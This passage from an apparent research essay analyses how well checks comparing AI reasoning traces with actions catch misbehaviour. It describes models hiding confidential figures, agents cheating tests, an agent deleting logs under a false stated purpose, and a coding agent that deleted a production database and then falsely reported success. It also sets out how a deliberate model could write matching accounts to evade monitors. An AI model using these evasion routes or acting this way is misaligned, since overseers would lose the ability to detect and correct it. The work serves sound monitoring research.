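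Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra was harder to monitor from its reasoning and easier to monitor from its actions. The latter is not always a good sign. In one test, both models hid the same confidential figures in a document. Sol used acrostics and image data, while Astra usually used conspicuous encoded comments. Astra scored higher because it hid the figures badly, and OpenAI notes that Astra was no less intent on hiding them.

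It is tempting to treat the success of reasoning monitors as evidence for consistency checks, but the two often succeed in opposite cases. Consider a coding agent whose tests can be cheated:

| Trace | Action | Monitor that predicts cheating from the trace | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to cheat | Cheats | Right | Silent |
| Plans honest work | Cheats | Misses it | Alarm |
| Empty or vague | Cheats | Probably misses it | Little to compare |
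| Plans to cheat | Works honestly | False alarm | Alarm |

OpenAI's tests count a wrong prediction from the trace as a monitor failure, but a consistency check uses that same error as its signal. If a monitor can recognise 80% of cheating from plans that the agent states openly and then carries out, a consistency check can catch at most the other 20%, and less if some of the remaining traces are empty. A high score on OpenAI's tests therefore suggests a low upper limit on the check's recall, at least for the kind of misbehaviour tested.

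The evidence that reasoning monitors lost with Astra mostly did not become evidence that a consistency check could use. Astra's score fell largely because its traces were shorter and omitted or weakened the evidence, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. In the impossible coding tasks, Astra's traces tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol's were more open about bypassing a constraint. A judge that accepted Astra's description would rate the action as consistent with the plan. On some health questions, the added information changed Astra's answers, but its traces gave reasons that appeared independent of that information. Those reasons supported the answers, so there was again no mismatch.

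Health questions that included a patient's opinion may be an exception. Astra's final answers to these questions cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. A consistency check could flag runs where the answer relies on the opinion but the trace leaves it out. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happened.

A monitor that sees the full transcript can look both for stated intent and for mismatches between the reasoning trace and the model's actions. OpenAI scores such a monitor only on whether it correctly answers the question about the model's behaviour, so the results don't show how much comparing trace and action contributes. A developer could measure this by running the monitor on the same transcripts with and without an instruction to make that comparison, and counting the additional cases it catches with the instruction.

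### Agreement across repeated runs

Comparing an agent's repeated attempts at the same task requires no reasoning trace. If the answers differ, at least some of them are wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 research questions ten times each, using tools to search for and retrieve documents. When a model followed at most two different sequences of actions across its ten attempts at a question, its answers were right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when it followed four or more.

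Mehta measured how well disagreement detects wrong answers by the area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The best measure of disagreement for each model gave these results:

| Model | Area under the curve | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 72% | 54% |
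| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 0.69 | 36% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 24% | 64% |

An alarm multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 6.5 for Gemini but only about 1.6 for Claude, the most accurate of the four models. Disagreement still did better than the models' stated confidence, which scored 0.48 to 0.55 for the three models tested.

Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% or 88% for three of the models, but left 38% to 46% of questions unanswered. It barely helped Gemini. Three runs also cost three times as much as one, whereas a joint judge adds one call per check. Which method is cheaper depends on the length of the task and the price of the judge.

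This method misses errors that a model repeats across runs. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, a model took nearly the same path every time and reached the wrong answer. Such cases made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, so the signal was weaker for Claude, the more reliable model. A consistency check might catch some of these errors if the trace and the answer disagree, but both methods miss a false belief that appears in every run and leads to a matching action.

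Repeated runs are also awkward to use for runtime monitoring. Mehta's tools only looked things up, so running them ten times did no harm, but an agent can't send a payment ten times to check its consistency. It could propose several next actions without carrying them out, but agreement on the second action alone gave areas under the curve of 0.49 to 0.60, close to chance. An operator would have to simulate the whole task or accept a much weaker signal.

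Mehta's results concern honest errors, where disagreement between runs often reflects a hard question. Misbehaviour needn't vary between runs. An agent that cheats whenever its tests are too hard to pass may cheat in every run, and the runs will then agree.

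## Deliberate evasion and evidence from outside the trace

Unlike an agent that makes an honest mistake, a model that misbehaves deliberately may have some control over whether a mismatch appears, because it writes the reasoning trace before it acts. OpenAI has studied whether models can reshape their reasoning when they know a monitor is reading it, and The Decoder reported that most of the frontier models in the study had little ability to do so. The newer GPT-6 Astra has more control over its trace than earlier OpenAI models, so this limit may not last.

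### Contradiction and false purpose

Suppose an agent deletes a server's logs because they record something it did earlier. If it writes that it will compress the logs but then deletes them, its account contradicts its action, and a competent judge should raise an alarm. If it writes that it is deleting old logs to free disk space, it describes the action accurately and only the reason is false. Neither the command nor its result shows why the agent deleted the logs.

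When only the stated reason is false, comparing the trace with the action reveals no mismatch. In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) found that monitors reading only the transcript missed most harm of this kind when the actions alone didn't reveal it, although a monitor caught nearly all the agents that produced such false accounts without help.

A consistency check therefore catches deliberate misbehaviour only when the model fails to write an account that matches its actions. How often that happens depends partly on the model's skill and partly on what it must give up to write a matching account.

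### What a matching account costs

Let A be the set of acts open to the agent, and let h(a) be how much an act a serves its hidden aim. For a stated purpose g, let C(g) be the acts that a judge would accept as carrying it out. Let G be the set of purposes that wouldn't alarm a monitor looking for bad intent. Without a consistency check, the agent can choose the act in A with the highest h. With one, the best it can do without an alarm is

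max over g in G of max over a in C(g) of h(a)

The most harm an agent can do while its stated reasoning matches its actions is at most what it could do without that restriction. The difference is how much the check reduces the maximum harm, and it is zero if an innocent purpose would lead the monitor to expect the most harmful act. An agent tidying a test server can delete logs and say it is removing old files, but no ordinary purpose in that task would lead the monitor to expect it to send the customer database to an outside address. The agent would have to give up that act or risk an alarm, but it could still choose other harmful acts that fit an innocent purpose.

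The check narrows the agent's choice of acts less when the stated purpose can be vague, because many acts fit a vague purpose. A developer could require the agent to name each file it will change, the reason for the change and the result it expects, which would make C(g) much smaller. But honest agents also write vague plans, so raising an alarm at every vague plan would increase the false-alarm rate. A broad assignment also makes evasion easier, because more purposes are plausible.

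Repetition has a cost too. Suppose that honest agents with a given purpose delete logs in 1% of runs, while one agent does so in 10%. On average, each of its runs adds

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) ≈ 0.14

to the logarithm of the odds that it isn't behaving like the others. After about 48 runs, the odds have grown a thousandfold. To avoid standing out, the agent would have to delete logs about as rarely as honest agents do. This protects against a habit but not against a single irreversible act, and the operator has to know the honest rate.

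A long task makes a false purpose harder to maintain because one purpose has to explain many acts. If each of ten acts is 50% likely under the true purpose and 25% likely under the stated one, together they favour the true purpose by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. A monitor can use this evidence only if it considers the true purpose. The agent can also revise its stated purpose during the task, as honest agents do.

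### Whether hard tasks force reasoning into the open

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued that it is hard for a model to hide its reasoning when a harmful act takes a lot of working out. A model that can't do a task without written steps has to write them where a monitor can read them. If it can reach an answer without writing anything, its trace may be a justification added afterwards, which would explain many earlier monitoring failures.

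This argument mainly supports monitors that look for intent, since a harmful plan carried out as stated leaves no mismatch for a consistency check to detect. But the two monitors complement each other, because the intent monitor can catch a model that states its harmful plan, and the consistency check can catch one that states a different plan.

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) replied in October that a trace can be necessary for the answer and still omit what a monitor is meant to detect. They had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid disease in cases where it had less than a 1% chance of being right without reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and another item in the patient's record influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

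The researchers then supplied each fact only after the reasoning had settled on an answer. This produced 7% and 14% of the original effects, so most of the influence seems to have acted through the written reasoning without being mentioned there. They expect traces to become informative when a model has to devote many consecutive steps to what is being monitored, but they haven't tested this. They also tested only harmless influences, on models with at most 31 billion parameters. Still, the result suggests that a hidden preference could tilt a long piece of necessary reasoning while the trace and the final action agree.

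### Training that rewards agreement

Developers can reward a model when its reasoning and action match. The expected agreement is

Σₜ P(t) × P(action matches t | t)

where t ranges over the statements the model might write. Training can raise the second factor, so that actions follow the reasoning. It can also shift the first factor towards statements that the model's usual actions already match, so that the reasoning fits the actions.

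Suppose a driving model goes straight in 90% of scenes, regardless of what it writes. It writes "go straight" in 60% of scenes and "steer" in the rest, so its actions match its writing in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, of scenes. If it learns to do what it writes, agreement can reach 100%. If it instead learns to write "go straight" every time, agreement rises to 90% with no change in its driving. A consistency check would raise fewer alarms in both cases and can't show which change occurred.

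The agreement reward in *Alpamayo-R1* uses the kind of label matching described earlier. It is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either differs or the software can't interpret the trace. The agreement score was 0.62 before this training and 0.53 with a reward for good reasoning alone. Adding the agreement reward raised it to 0.85. The path also became more accurate, but the rate of close encounters with other road users rose slightly, from 5.8% to 6.2%. The rate fell to 3.7% only after the developers added a reward for safe driving, which left agreement almost unchanged.

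*WorkDrive* (2026) isolates the effect better, because agreement was its only reward apart from a format check. Its model drives through roadworks and declares a steering category before it plans a path. Agreement between the two rose from 80.2% to 100%, while the share of paths that hit an obstacle fell from 11.5% to 7.0%. The fall in collisions shows that training changed the paths and not only the declarations. The declarations may have changed too, since most of the earlier mismatches paired a declared turn with a straight path, and the model could fix those by changing either one. The reward didn't check the written reasoning before the declaration, so the 100% doesn't cover that text.

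Experiments that alter the trace give some evidence of which change took place. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted reasoning affected Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as much as it affected the earlier Alpamayo R1. They credit the newer model's additional training to make its reasoning and actions agree, but it also had a stronger base model and more data. Wagner and colleagues found that making the output of both Alpamayo models more random reduced agreement much more than it reduced driving quality. This fits the earlier evidence that the camera images influence the paths more than the words do.

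Rewarding agreement may have side effects. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5 lost 33.7 percentage points on questions about cause and effect in driving, and identifies the agreement reward as a probable cause. But this attribution rests on a comparison of only three models whose training differed in several ways.

Rewarding a model for agreement between its reasoning and its actions can also make the check less sensitive. Suppose that training cuts the share of good actions that show a mismatch from 20% to 2%, and the share of harmful actions that do from 78% to 40%. An alarm then multiplies the odds of harm by 20 instead of 3.9, but the check catches only about half as many harmful actions as before. A developer who measures only the overall rate of agreement would see it improve and wouldn't notice that the check was missing more harmful actions.

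The judge used at run time should also differ from the one used in training. Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model with a judge that was least accurate at checking the model's description of the scene and the link between that description and the justification. Their model did worse on those two points than one trained with another judge. A monitor built on the training judge would have the same weaknesses, so it would likely miss the faults that training had left behind.

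### Accidental pressure and training for monitorability

Developers can also put pressure on traces accidentally. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's main score for how well a monitor can read a trace, warns about penalties for long reasoning and accidental pressure from other stages of training. OpenAI later found that, during reinforcement learning for several models, it had accidentally given some of the language models that graded the results access to the reasoning traces.

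OpenAI found the problem when it built a system to scan its training runs for this kind of error. It reported that access to the traces had no easily measurable effect on the grades, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that substantial damage was unlikely.

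Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, received an early draft of OpenAI's account. Its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI, but describes damage that the evidence could miss. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those attempts and received a lower grade each time, it might have learned to stop mentioning the goal while its overall score stayed the same. The review estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed such statements. It also says that Anthropic accidentally exposed traces in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

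A consistency check wouldn't reveal this damage. If a model stops mentioning a goal but still describes its actions accurately, its traces and actions continue to match.

Developers can also train models to disclose more. In October 2026, *Learning to Be Monitored* tested three ways to do this. The first gave a copy of the model extra guidance to explain how it used a piece of added information, then trained the model on the copy's examples with the guidance removed. The second rewarded traces that helped a monitor, and the third gave the model guidance on its own attempts. All three generally made the traces easier to monitor.

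The same paper shows how uncertain such measurements can be. In the earlier example with hints, the monitor's score of 0.75 (45% divided by 60%) assumes that every flagged answer was one the hint had caused. If the monitor instead flagged as many of the other answers as possible, it would have caught only

(0.45 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.60 = 8%

of those the hint had caused. The true share could be anywhere from 8% to 75%. In one test, training raised a score based on the upper limit by 12 points and lowered one based on the lower limit by 6. Some of the tasks did involve deception and deliberate underperformance, but the prompts supplied the motive. The results don't show whether a model with a motive of its own would become equally open.

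### Different judges with the same evidence

If an outside source catches a share e of the misbehaviour that leaves no mismatch, the combined recall is

d + (1 − d)e

where d is the recall ceiling of the consistency check. With d and e both at 50%, the two together catch 75%. If a model learns to avoid every mismatch, d falls to zero and only the outside source catches anything. The check may still help by forcing the model to commit to a purpose that other evidence can test.

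The simplest addition is a judge from another model family, which makes errors in judgement more independent, though different families share many errors. Nguyen and colleagues had three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google label driving traces by majority vote. On 200 samples, the majority labels agreed nearly perfectly with human labels. The labels covered what a trace stated, such as the intended action or the colour of a traffic light, so the result supports using a panel to find contradictions.

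If a model states a false purpose and the transcript contains no sign of the real reason, a panel of judges can't recover that reason even if their errors are independent, because they all receive the same transcript. Shiromani and Richter found that false accounts misled judges from different model families.

### Records of what happened

Records come from the computer system instead of the model, so what the model writes doesn't affect them. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) describes a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a user's production database, although the user had told it not to make destructive changes without permission. The agent then reported that the task was complete. The database's records would have contradicted that report, but only after the data was gone.

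If a model describes its action accurately, its account will match the records even if its stated reason is false. But a stated reason often implies facts that software can check. If an agent says it deleted logs to free disk space, the disk should have been nearly full and the logs should have taken up a useful amount of it. A reason that fails this test deserves investigation, whether the model was mistaken or dishonest. The test can't expose a false reason when both conditions hold, because freeing space would then be a plausible reason to delete the logs.

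Shiromani and Richter found that a correct solution to the same task helped a monitor catch 48% of the cases described earlier, compared with 3% to 10% for most monitors that had only the transcript. However, most real tasks don't come with a correct solution. They suggest running an independent test of the work instead of asking a model to compare two versions. Records also need to be stored where the agent can't edit them, or they are no longer independent.

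### A specification taken from the user's request

A specification states in advance what the agent should achieve and what it must not do. Since it comes from the user's request, the agent can't change it by giving a plausible reason for an action. In Batole and colleagues' system, a language model translates the request into a goal and a list of constraints in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. It then breaks the goal into steps and records what must be true before each step and what should be true afterwards.

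The system intercepts every action before it runs. If the agent tries to skip a required step, the system blocks the action and identifies what is missing. It also checks commands for dangerous patterns. It can approve an action, ask the user to confirm it, return it for revision, or reject it. In the database example, it would block the command that removes whole tables and suggest one that changes their structure instead.

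On 144 tasks, the system cut the failure rate from 77% to 39% and raised the average quality of completed work from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. Agents corrected themselves after 68% of blocked actions. These are good results for preventing mistakes, but the tests didn't include agents trying to get past the system. Feedback that helps an honest agent correct an action could also help a dishonest one find an action the system accepts.

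The specification can also be wrong, because a language model translates the request into it and may misread an ambiguous request just as the agent does. The request itself may also permit the harmful act. For example, "Free some disk space" allows an agent to delete old logs, and no rule derived from that request would protect logs needed as evidence. Operators therefore need standing rules that don't depend on the request, such as a ban on deleting audit records.

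### Signals from inside the model

A probe is a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It doesn't depend on the words the model chooses, but it does depend on the model's beliefs, so it can't correct a false belief that the model actually holds. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes to predict whether a model needed a tool to solve a task. To determine whether it did, they had the model attempt each task without tools.

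The probes read the model's activations before it had written anything. Across six models, they predicted whether a tool was needed with an area under the curve between 0.89 and 0.96, substantially better than the models' own stated reasoning. Asking two Llama models to reason first caused many failures because they described calling a tool but never made a valid call. A consistency check should catch that mismatch, but the probes could identify the need for a tool before the mismatch occurred.

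The rarity of misbehaviour would be as much of a problem for a probe this accurate as for a consistency check. If the probe's scores for real cases and for all others follow bell curves of equal width, an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 means that it catches about half of the real cases when it flags 1% of the others. Because real cases are rare, most of its alarms would be false.

Finding training examples is a bigger problem. Sun and colleagues could test directly whether a model needed a tool, but no comparable test shows why a model deleted a file. A developer could instruct a model to pursue a hidden purpose and train a probe on its activations, but these might differ from the activations of a model that developed such a purpose during training. Shiromani and Richter also caution that when a probe detects more than a model's stated judgement reveals, this doesn't by itself show that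 the model is concealing what it knows.
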